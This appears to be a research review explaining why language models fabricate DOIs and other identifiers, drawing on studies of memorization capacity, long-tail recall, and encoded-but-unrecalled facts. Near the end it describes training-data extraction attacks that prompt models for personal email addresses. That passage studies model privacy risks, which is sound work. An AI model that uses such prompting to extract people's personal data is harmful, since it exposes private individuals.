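Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on facts about invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. The models stored 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 after 100 exposures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences and calculated how much better each model could compress the sequences it had seen, which gave about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar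 method with random labels and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter, which it describes as an amount its models achieved, not an upper limit. All three estimates come from models that are small by current standards and were trained on artificial data.

Even by the lowest of these estimates, a model with billions of parameters can store far more than an ontology's codes. The phenotype test described earlier had 18,988 terms. Choosing the right code from 18,988 takes log₂ 18,988, or about 14.2 bits, so the whole list takes about 270,000 bits. At 0.8 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 6.4 billion bits, about 24,000 times as much. Yet Llama 3.1 8B gave the right code for only 0.5% of the phenotype terms that Pericharla and colleagues tested.

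This bound is rough and leaves out some of the information the model must store. It assumes that the model already knows which codes exist. Without that knowledge, learning all seven digits takes about 23 bits per code, or about 440,000 bits for the list. The model also has to recognize each term's name and synonyms, and it has to store everything else it learns from its training data in the same parameters.

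Capacity could matter for much larger collections. A model that had to learn the DOIs of 100 million articles would need at least 27 bits per DOI to tell them apart, or 2.7 billion bits in total. That is more than 40% of what the 8-billion-parameter model can store by the lowest estimate, but less than 1% of the capacity of a model with 405 billion parameters.

The most important omission is how often each fact appears in training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures per fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, while the average phenotype code appears 1.1 times in PubMed Central. Training data has other sources and may include several copies of the same page, but most of these codes surely fall far short of 1,000 exposures. A model with billions of bits of unused capacity can still fail to learn a code that appears only once in its training data.

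Irrelevant training text also reduces a model's capacity to store facts, and it affects rare facts much more than common ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, their models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times during training, but by a factor of only 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. Nearly all real training data is irrelevant to any one identifier, even though it isn't junk.

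### Why larger models need fewer copies

Larger models recall more of the phenotype codes, even if an 8-billion-parameter model has enough room for all of them. This is probably because larger models also learn more from each exposure. In the *Hubble* experiments, where researchers controlled the number of copies of each text, the larger model memorized texts after fewer copies.

Smith and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Such a network can't give every concept a separate direction, so the directions overlap, and retrieving one fact also brings up traces of others. For random directions in *N* dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/√N, so quadrupling the dimensions halves the interference between two facts.

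In this account, repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and the model recalls the fact if that signal is stronger than the interference. The signal from a code that appears five times might be too weak in a small model but strong enough in a large one. Smith and colleagues use this account to motivate their formula and acknowledge that their data don't prove it, since other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

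The pattern also holds for other rare facts, which researchers call long-tail knowledge because a few facts appear often and many more appear rarely. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the people or things involved, and that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, extended this to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The 1,400 questions asked for facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a little-known museum opened. Each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token.

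Li also tested whether newer models store more facts than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning has improved much faster, and small models now reason as well as much larger ones did a few years ago. If recall of arbitrary identifiers follows the same pattern as recall of the facts in this test, better training methods alone won't make a small model good at it.

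Li's method probably makes the effect of model size look more consistent than it is. Li used six models of increasing strength to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped the roughly 15% that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. The questions also didn't ask for identifiers. A founding year has perhaps 500 plausible values, or about 9 bits, and a model can narrow it down by knowing the period. Knowing what a term means is much less help in recalling its seven-digit code.

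Even the strongest models miss most of the rarest facts. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on the whole test and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, but the best models scored only 22 to 28% on the most obscure group of questions. Li suspects that some of those correct answers were lucky guesses.

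## How a fabricated identifier is put together

Most fabricated references contain a lot of real material. They often name an existing journal and active researchers, and their DOIs may begin correctly. Studies of memorized text help explain why. Even when a model reproduces a training passage exactly, it can predict some tokens from general patterns and has to recall only the rest. When it can't recall those, it still writes other tokens in their place.

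### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted Pythia models' memorized text into three types. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens from the training data, wrote the next 32 exactly.

- Recitation covers passages with at least six copies in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licenses.
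- Reconstruction covers passages with fewer copies that follow a template. The researchers looked for only two kinds, repeated phrases and numbers that rise in equal steps, such as "28-63, 28-64, 28-65".
- Recollection covers the rest.

The 12-billion-parameter model recited about 1.57 million passages, reconstructed 55,000 and recollected 250,000. It recollected over 13 times as many passages as the 70-million-parameter model but reconstructed less than twice as many. Even a very small model can continue a simple pattern, but memorizing rare text takes a larger one.

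In Prashanth and colleagues' counts, the number of reconstructed passages rose by 7,400 to 8,200 between each checkpoint and the next. These counts don't support their suggestion that the largest model suddenly got better at templates near the end of training.

In this taxonomy, reconstruction always gives the right answer because the researchers started with passages that the models had reproduced exactly. For identifiers, the term also covers wrong results. A model that continues "28-63, 28-64" with "28-65" is right because the pattern allows only one answer, while the pattern of a DOI allows thousands.

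Two of the published examples of recollection resemble identifiers. One is a passage with five copies that includes the Supreme Court citation "Williams v. Taylor, 529 U.S. 362, 405". That count covers only exact copies of the passage, and the citation surely appears in many other legal documents. The other is computer code with two long file codes. The visible part of the second file code differs from the first by one character, so the model could have copied most of it from the preceding text. Neither example shows that a model can learn an arbitrary identifier from a handful of exposures.

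In *Guess or Recall?* (2025), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tested whether the three types correspond to different processes inside the model. Pythia, like most language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately. The researchers trained small classifiers to identify a passage's type from the attention patterns alone.

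The classifiers often confused the types. On the hardest one to identify, they scored 64.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. They did much better, scoring at least 89.0, when Dentan and colleagues used three categories: text the model hadn't memorized, text it could largely guess from the preceding tokens, and text it had to recall. Guessing relied more on the lower layers and recall on the upper ones. Rare "recollected" passages had no attention pattern of their own, but the classifiers had no data from the feed-forward blocks and so couldn't have detected a difference there.

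### Does memorized text have its own store?

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that exact recall relies on the same features a model uses to write ordinary text, not on a dedicated part of the network that stores memorized strings.

The researchers took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two copies of each on the same data. One copy also saw new passages from web pages published after the original training data ended. Any difference between the two copies should therefore come from those passages. They also tried shuffled versions, with the tokens of each passage in random order.

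After a single exposure, even the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 consecutive tokens of an ordinary passage and five of a shuffled one. Five tokens would be enough for an ontology code, but that figure is the best result from many prompts, all taken from the passage itself. With repeated exposure, models usually memorized longer stretches of ordinary passages than of shuffled ones. If they simply stored each passage under a unique label, word order should have mattered less.

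Huang and colleagues then tested what each memorized token depended on. They replaced the model's internal representation of a prompt token with one from unrelated text and checked whether the next memorized token changed. Many later tokens didn't depend on the prompt. A closing parenthesis, for example, depended on the opening one. In passages without a clear structure, the memorized tokens depended on more of the prompt, especially on its rare tokens.

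The copy that had never seen the passages still predicted about 25% of the memorized tokens correctly. For the rest, the researchers transferred internal states into it from the copy that had memorized the passages. In most layers, more than half of the transfers that produced the right next token still did so when the receiving copy used its own weights for that layer's computation. These transfers could produce one or two memorized tokens but almost never four. A few early layers differed more between the copies and probably held more of the memorized information.

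This argument is strongest for the predictable parts of an identifier. To get an arbitrary item number right, a model must store information specific to that number, and the dispute is about how separate that information is from everything else the model stores.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that models may store memorized random strings more separately from their general abilities than memorized natural text. They trained small models on children's stories, with either 100 whole stories or 100 strings of random tokens repeated 128 times each. They then switched off the neurons that seemed responsible for the repeated text. Removing the random strings did little damage to the model's general performance, while removing the stories did more. Arbitrary identifiers resemble the random strings, although they usually appear in ordinary sentences.

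Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. In three layers, they removed the components of the weights that had the least effect on the model's average error. The share of memorized training passages that it still reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

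| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

Accuracy on common facts mostly held up, but accuracy on some rare kinds, such as the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78%. This is evidence against a store used only for verbatim text. Reasoning was almost unaffected, which is evidence against the view that memorization and general ability are inseparable. Merullo and colleagues didn't test identifiers, but accuracy on rare codes would probably fall at least as much as accuracy on rare facts.

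Findings from 2026 differ on where memorization is located in a model. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) removed memorization from Pythia by changing a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) suppressed it by removing redundant attention heads. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) hypothesizes that early layers prepare the memorized content and later layers turn it into output, which could reconcile some of the findings.

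*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (November 2026) proposes another division of labor, in which attention heads identify the sequence and feed-forward blocks store its contents. It also reports that large models can memorize a sequence after one exposure. Huang and colleagues ruled this out only for models of up to about 7 billion parameters under normal training conditions, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

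*Reason to Rote* (2025) supports the idea that memorization and general reasoning share components. The components a model used to solve problems by general rules appeared to be a subset of those it used to reproduce memorized wrong answers. The overlap is probably partial, with the model adding specific information about a string to processes it also uses for other text. If that information is weak or missing, those processes still run.

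### A reference made of real parts

GPT-4.1 combined real and invented parts in one of the references it wrote for Niimi. The model had to suggest recent papers on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for generating images, and it cited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", a paper that doesn't exist.

Two real papers by the same authors resemble it. "Generative adversarial nets" appeared in *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* in 2014, and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020.

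| Part | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie, Mirza, Xu, Warde-Farley, Ozair, Bengio | Both papers, which also list Aaron Courville |
| Year | 2023 | Neither paper, but the prompt's sample record had this year |
| Main title | Generative Adversarial Nets | The 2014 paper |
| Subtitle | A Review and New Perspectives | Neither paper |
| Journal | Communications of the ACM | The 2020 paper |
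| Volume and issue | 66(2) | Neither paper, but volume 66 is the one for 2023 |
| Pages | 84–96 | Neither paper |

Niimi describes the subtitle as typical of surveys and notes that several GAN surveys have similar titles. "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", a well-known 2013 survey by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, is an even closer match. The model may have taken the subtitle from there, since Bengio is also an author of both GAN papers, but the output alone can't prove it.

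The missing author, Courville, is another clue. One of Google Scholar's citation formats shortens long author lists to the first six names and the last, which leaves him out. His name is also missing from the "true" record in Niimi's comparison. GPT-4.1 may therefore have learned the list from references that people had copied in the shortened format.

The 2020 paper had 19,612 citations, far above Niimi's threshold for nearly exact recall. Niimi therefore attributes the error to interference between similar records, using a Hopfield network as an analogy. This simple model of associative memory stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape. Given part of a pattern, it moves downhill to the nearest low point and retrieves the whole. If two stored patterns are very similar, their low points can merge into one that matches neither, called a spurious attractor. In the same way, the records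 of the two GAN papers might merge into a record of a paper that doesn't exist.

Niimi calls this a "conceptual analogy". Earlier research showed that the attention calculation in language models can be written as an update step in a modern Hopfield network. But attention retrieves information from the text the model is processing, whereas bibliographic records learned in training are stored in its weights. The result therefore doesn't show that these records behave like attractors.

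A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 was required to give the year before the title. Once it had written 2023, neither real title fitted the date, but these authors could plausibly have published a review of their earlier work that year. This explanation is also untested, but it assumes only ordinary token-by-token prediction.

Niimi's other examples combine real parts in similar ways. In a reference on customer analysis, the authors, the start of the title and the journal came from different real studies. In another, GPT-4.1 gave the correct title of a paper by Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer but kept only Shazeer as an author and added four other names.

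### Four models, five kinds of instructions

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, examined how instructions change the result. In a study from March 2026, they gave four models 144 questions from six areas of research. The models had no search tool and had to write a paragraph with references under five conditions:

- a basic request for five references
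- a request for references from a certain range of years
- a request for a survey of the literature with eight references
- an instruction not to claim access to memorized training documents
- all three constraints together, with eight references

An automated tool looked for each of the 17,443 resulting references in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two large bibliographic databases. It scored the best match as follows:

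score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. The tool classified a reference as existing if it scored at least 0.85, as fabricated if it scored below 0.60, and as unresolved otherwise. The DOI isn't part of the score, so a reference to a real paper can count as existing even if its DOI is wrong.

| References classified as existing | Basic | Year range | Survey | No claims of access | All three |
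|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute rates, which are a poor guide to current models. When the models had to cite papers from a set range of years, at most 2.6% of their references had a date outside it, but far fewer of the papers existed than without this restriction. The models could follow the rule by writing a suitable year, whether or not they could recall a paper from that period. The ranges all ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, so the instruction also steered the models toward recent papers, which they know least well.

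The survey request lowered the rates of the two smaller models but raised Claude Sonnet's, perhaps because a broad request lets a model choose papers it can recall.

The low rates don't mean that all the other references were invented. Between 36% and 61% were unresolved, depending on the model and condition. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real. They couldn't determine whether the other 15 were real.

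Zhao, Tang and Qian describe four recurring errors, without saying how common each one is. Some references gave a real journal or conference for a paper that had never appeared there. Others combined the surnames of researchers in the field who hadn't written any such paper together. Some titles were close paraphrases of real ones. Some DOIs had the right format but were invalid, and others were missing or replaced by "n/a". Models left out DOIs more often when they had to avoid claiming access to memorized documents.

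Test results differ on which part of a reference models get wrong most often. Rao and Callison-Burch, summarizing earlier research on references to real papers, report that titles are the most reliable part and DOIs the least. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which collected about 12,000 computer science references from each model, every model did worst on authors. A list of authors gives a model many chances to make a mistake, so this result may depend on whether one wrong name makes the whole list count as wrong.

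### Repetition and invention

When a model can't recall an answer, it may repeat something it has already written, produce degenerate text that repeats a pattern with small changes, or hallucinate new facts. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied these three behaviors in *From Loops to Oops* and called them fallback behaviors.

To provoke these behaviors, the researchers asked for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five. They used 95 such lists, all on common topics, and classified each item as correct, repeated or hallucinated.

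Small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave more correct answers but also more invented ones. The same happened when the prompt didn't ask for a particular number of items. From smaller to larger models, the average number of repetitions per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Longer training and training to follow instructions usually had a similar effect.

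The behaviors also tended to appear in a fixed order within a single answer. Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model usually began with correct facts, then invented some, then repeated itself. Raising the temperature made the model repeat itself less, but it also invented more and gave fewer correct answers.

Ivgi and colleagues give a list of web addresses that differ only in their last characters as an example of degenerate text. Very small models produce something similar when they fill in a template in response to a request for references. These errors are easy to notice because the strings are nearly identical. A larger model is more likely to write a different plausible string each time, so a reader has to look up each one.

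The newest models in that study were from the Llama 3 family, released in 2024. The 70-billion-parameter chat version often stopped early or changed the subject, but a similar share of the facts it did give were invented. Later models also seem to write fewer references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, two GPT-5 models gave 3,555 and 3,293 references, while the other eight models each gave between 5,393 and 9,117. The biomedical test described earlier showed that invention persists in models from 2026. Neither study shows whether current models still go from invention to repetition within an answer.

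### A DOI, token by token

The DOI of the *Lancet* letter from May 2026, `10.1016/S0140-6736(26)00603-3`, can serve as an example of the whole process. Suppose a model splits numbers into groups of up to three digits. It has learned how the journal's DOIs look, including that the five-digit item number rarely exceeds 2,500, but it hasn't memorized this DOI. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

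| Tokens | What the model needs to know | Chance of getting them right |
|---|---|---|
| `10` `.` | The format of a DOI | Nearly 100% |
| `101` `6` | The publisher's prefix | 98% |
| `/S` | The publisher's format for this journal | 95% |
| `014` `0` `-` `673` `6` | The journal's serial number | 97% |
| `(` `26` `)` | The year | 90% |
| `006` | This particular DOI | 4% |
| `03` | This particular DOI | 1% |
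| `-` | The format | Nearly 100% |
| `3` | This DOI, or the rule for the check digit | 10% |

The model has about an 81% chance of getting everything right up to the closing bracket, but only about a 1 in 31,000 chance of getting the whole DOI right, even though 14 of the 17 tokens are easy to predict.

At `006`, the model has about 25 plausible groups of digits to choose from. Greedy decoding might choose one with a probability of only 6% because the others are less likely. The output doesn't show this probability, so the digits look as certain as the prefix. The model then treats them as given and writes two more digits, a hyphen and a final digit.

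The check digit affects whether a wrong DOI fails to resolve or leads to another article. It can take 11 values, so even if the wrong item number belongs to another article, a model that guesses the check digit has only about a 1 in 11 chance of completing that article's DOI. Most wrong guesses therefore don't resolve. Many other DOIs have no check digit, and a wrong guess is then more likely to belong to another paper. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to supply the DOIs of 50 publications. It left 38 blank and got the other 12 wrong. Eight of those didn't resolve, and four belonged to other publications.

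Even the prefix of a DOI can be wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which rechecked the references in survey papers about AI, found 12 DOIs that had the Association for Computing Machinery's prefix but were given for papers from other publishers. A model might produce that prefix because it is common in computer science. However, most of the apparently false references in that audit were real ones that software had garbled while extracting text from PDFs, so a language model may not have caused all 12 errors.

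If the model had memorized the DOI, the probabilities would differ mainly at the item number and the check digit. The first group of digits may be the hardest to recall. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, found that some parts of a model can both start and continue a memorized passage, while others can only continue it. A model might therefore fail to produce `006` from the letter's title alone, yet write `03-3` correctly if given `006`.

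## Identifiers that are stored but not recalled

If a model can't produce a paper's DOI from its title but can complete the DOI when given the beginning, it has stored digits that it failed to recall. A wrong identifier therefore doesn't prove that the model never learned the right one. Large models often fail to recall ordinary facts they have stored, but there is much less evidence that this happens with arbitrary identifiers.

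### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact connects two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig. The researchers wrote ten questions per fact:

- Two encoding tests supply the Wikipedia text that comes before the answer, usually about 100 words. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, a question replaces the last sentence.
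- Four questions come without the passage. Two are direct and ask for the thing that the text mentions second. Two are reversed and ask for the thing that it mentions first. One question of each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other uses everyday language.
- Four more are multiple-choice versions of those questions.

Each model answered every question eight times. The grade g(q) of a question is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out answers that were only partly right or couldn't be graded. The definitions are then

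encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tests
known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without the passage

The researchers measured knowledge with and without thinking, the intermediate text that many recent models write before they answer. They always measured encoding without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out the answer.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 2025, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them (26 to 34% elsewhere in the paper). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11 to 12%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

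The definitions create part of the gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but counts as known only after four out of four. Someone who wants a DOI needs an answer in only one direction. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed this easier standard for about 17%.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth.

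| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| The same, plus facts recalled only with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Rarity reduced this model's recall much more than its encoding. But models have a good chance of learning even a little-read Wikipedia page, because developers favor Wikipedia as training data and many other sites copy it. The phenotype codes described earlier appear in PubMed Central only about once each, so models may not encode 94.5% of them.

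Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, another case of the reversal curse. GPT-5 answered reversed questions correctly for 74.0% of encoded facts, about nine percentage points below its rate on direct questions. Thinking cut the gap to about two points. When the questions were multiple-choice, reversed ones were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the connection in both directions and only had trouble producing the answer.

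A connection stored in only one direction could also explain the multiple-choice result. Once "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and check whether the Boardwalk fits, which is the original direction of the sentence. Models rarely produce an ontology term's name from its code, and a multiple-choice test of those codes would be ambiguous in the same way.

### Correct answers inside a model that gives wrong ones

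Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers in a model's intermediate layers. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each question where the model didn't favor the right first token, they did the following:

1. They recorded the model's internal state at layers between 40% and 90% of its depth, just before the answer.
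2. They converted each state into scores for possible tokens. The simplest converter, called the logit lens, applies the model's own final output step early. They also fitted two others, one of which was a small classifier trained to pick out correct answers.
3. They called the answer readable if its first token beat those of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind.

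The logit lens found a readable answer in 23 to 42% of the failures, depending on the model, and the classifier found one in 27 to 31%. All three converters agreed on only 10 to 16% of the failures. A classifier trained on random labels found an answer in 10 to 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine tokens. The real classifier did at least twice as well in most models, so the models contained some of the information.

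This would be a weak test of recall for an identifier. Picking the right one of nine options takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits of information, while specifying a seven-digit code takes about 23. A first token such as `000` also does little to narrow down the rest of a phenotype code.

Ruscio and Thompson then raised the correct first token's support in the final layer to the level typical of the model's successful answers. With this edit, 83 to 93% of the failures began with the right token, but only 31 to 38% ended in a correct answer. Most identifiers have more tokens than a person's name. The edit also requires knowing the answer in advance.

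Their most useful result for identifiers comes from changing the prompt. For 18 to 45 questions per model, they found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that failed. They then copied the internal state about three quarters of the way through the network from the successful prompt into the failing one. This recovered the right first token in 56 to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. The fact was already stored in the parameters, and the prompt determined whether the model recalled it.

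Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons. Both results can be true, because a change of wording can help a model recall some facts and keep it from recalling others, leaving the average the same. The eight open models are also much weaker than GPT-5.

### From facts to identifiers

The argument that models also store identifiers they can't recall has two premises and a conclusion:

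1. An extraction attack supplies the text that came before a string in training, whereas a user's question supplies different text.
2. Recall depends on how close the prompt is to that original text.
3. Some of the identifiers that models get wrong may therefore be encoded.

How much the prompts differ depends on the request. In a bibliography, a DOI follows the authors, title, journal and page numbers. A model that writes a complete reference produces those details first, and if they are right, it has rebuilt much of the original context before it reaches the DOI. A bare question about a paper's DOI provides much less of that context.

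The closest test of the second premise used email addresses. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) asked GPT-Neo for 3,238 addresses from the Enron emails, which are part of its public training data. They left out Enron's own addresses because these follow an obvious pattern, and they kept a separate count of correct answers that matched no standard pattern of first and last names.

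| Prompt for GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | Correct | Correct, no standard pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in training | 285 (8.80%) | 42 |
| The 50 tokens before it | 177 (5.47%) | 27 |
| An imitation email header with the person's name | 40 (1.24%) | 4 |
| "the email address of [name] is" | 1 (0.03%) | 1 |

The less the prompt resembled the training text, the fewer addresses the model got right. This was also true of addresses without a standard pattern. When the researchers removed the line "Original Message" from the imitation header, the number of correct answers fell from 40 to zero. But the model failed on 91% of the addresses even with 200 tokens of original text, so for most of its wrong answers there is no sign that it had encoded the right one. Similarly, models in *Hubble* needed far more help from the prompt than a name. *Quantifying Association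 Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) also found that accuracy was low when a name and an address seldom occurred together.

Completing an identifier correctly in context doesn't prove that the model encoded it either, because the passage may reveal the answer. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this in mGPT, an older family of multilingual models with public training data. They measured overlap as the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the target, divided by the target's length. When the 13-billion-parameter model completed an email address correctly, the overlap averaged 90%, compared with 50% when it failed. For phone numbers, the figures were 85% and 18%. Many of the correct phone numbers were fax numbers or extensions that differed by a digit or two from a number in the prompt.

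With less than half of the string in the prompt, the success rate was close to zero. This result is a serious objection to the email results from GPT-Neo, since Huang and colleagues didn't measure how much of each address the preceding text contained. It doesn't show that models never memorize such strings, because the mGPT models reproduced only about 1% of the addresses in the first place, and GPT-2 and ChatGPT have produced random-looking URLs that couldn't be inferred from their prompts.

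The Wikipedia facts have a similar weakness. Most of the answers are names, dates, places and similar details, which a passage can narrow down even when it doesn't contain them. Calderon and colleagues filtered out answers that seemed guessable but didn't compare the models' scores with scores on similar, unseen passages. One of their 19 answer types is "identifier", but the published breakdown groups it with titles and classifications.

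The kind of text that contains an identifier may also affect recall. In *FictionalQA* (2025), Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues trained models on invented events, using either structured fact sheets or varied documents such as news stories and blog posts. The models memorized the fact sheets almost completely, but training on them improved question answering the least. DOIs mostly appear in bibliographies, which resemble fact sheets more than news stories. The comparison is imperfect because there were only 100 sheets, so the models saw each one many times, and because the researchers wrote the questions from the documents, which may include details that the sheets lack.

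It is therefore plausible that models store but fail to recall identifiers that appear fairly often in training data, especially in one fixed context. If an identifier appears only once or twice, it is still more likely that the model never stored it. Larger models could differ from GPT-Neo, since they store far more.

### Thinking about arbitrary digits

Thinking may help a model recall arbitrary identifiers, even though nobody can reason from the word "ataxia" to HP:0001251. It helped on the Wikipedia test, where most questions required no reasoning either. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons for this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

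One is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% and from 45.7% to 55.4%, not far below the 27.9% and 56.9% the model reached with its own thinking. Writing the phrase only once helped less, and very long filler lowered accuracy again. Since the filler has no content, this effect could in principle help with a code as much as with a name.

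The other reason thinking helps is that related facts make the answer easier to recall. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but got it right after listing the earlier kings. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt. Accuracy rose even with thinking switched off. On one set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of that gap, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question.

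Few related facts could help a model recall a DOI. Thinking could help it recall the journal and the year, which determine the predictable part of the string, but not the item number. In the *Lancet* format, thinking could also help the model calculate the check digit, but the check digit is no use without the right item number.

Codes with a hierarchy are more promising. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested models on medical codes such as 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, scored 77.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, scored 54.1%. Prompting both models to go through the hierarchy from chapter to range to code shrank the gap from 23.7 points to 7.5. The models were given each code and chose its meaning from several options, so they never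 had to produce a code. The digits of a phenotype code don't follow a hierarchy, so a model can't go through them in this way.

Thinking also helps little when a model has stored little of what it needs to recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from 2025, to think in ways that led to correct trivia answers. Its score on the trivia test rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, a set of much harder factual questions, its score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, an increase that isn't statistically significant.

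None of these four studies tests arbitrary strings separately. Extra computation is the best reason to expect some benefit, and any benefit should be limited to strings the model has already encoded.

### An experiment with DOIs

A direct test would ask one model for the same DOIs in several ways. The model's training data must be public so that researchers can count how often each DOI appears and see the text around it. Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, would be suitable, and it has a version that generates reasoning before answering. In Ma and Hewitt's test, this reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's trivia score from 41.4% to 55.1%.

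The researchers would first sort DOIs into groups by the number of training documents that contain both the DOI and the paper's title, for example 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They would add control DOIs from the same journals that are newer than the training data. Only the arbitrary digits would count toward the score. The model would then get four kinds of prompt:

- a plain question that gives the title and authors and asks for the DOI
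- the original bibliography text up to the DOI's arbitrary digits, leaving out any passage that contains those digits elsewhere
- a new bibliography entry with the same details in a different style, to separate a familiar format from a familiar passage
- a choice between the correct DOI and three real ones from the same journal and year that are about equally common in the training data

The model would have to answer every prompt except the plain question without thinking, so that thinking doesn't affect the measure of encoding. It would answer the plain question without thinking, with thinking, and with filler of the same length as the thinking.

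The controls matter most for the multiple-choice prompt. In *FictionalQA*, training raised multiple-choice scores even on events that the models had never seen, and guessing alone gets one question in four right. With 1,000 DOIs per group, a success rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect differences like those in the email study.

| Original text | Plain question | Multiple choice | Likely explanation |
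|---|---|---|---|
| Well above controls | Near controls | Well above controls | Encoded but not recalled |
| Well above controls | Near controls | Near controls | Tied to one passage, with little connection to the title |
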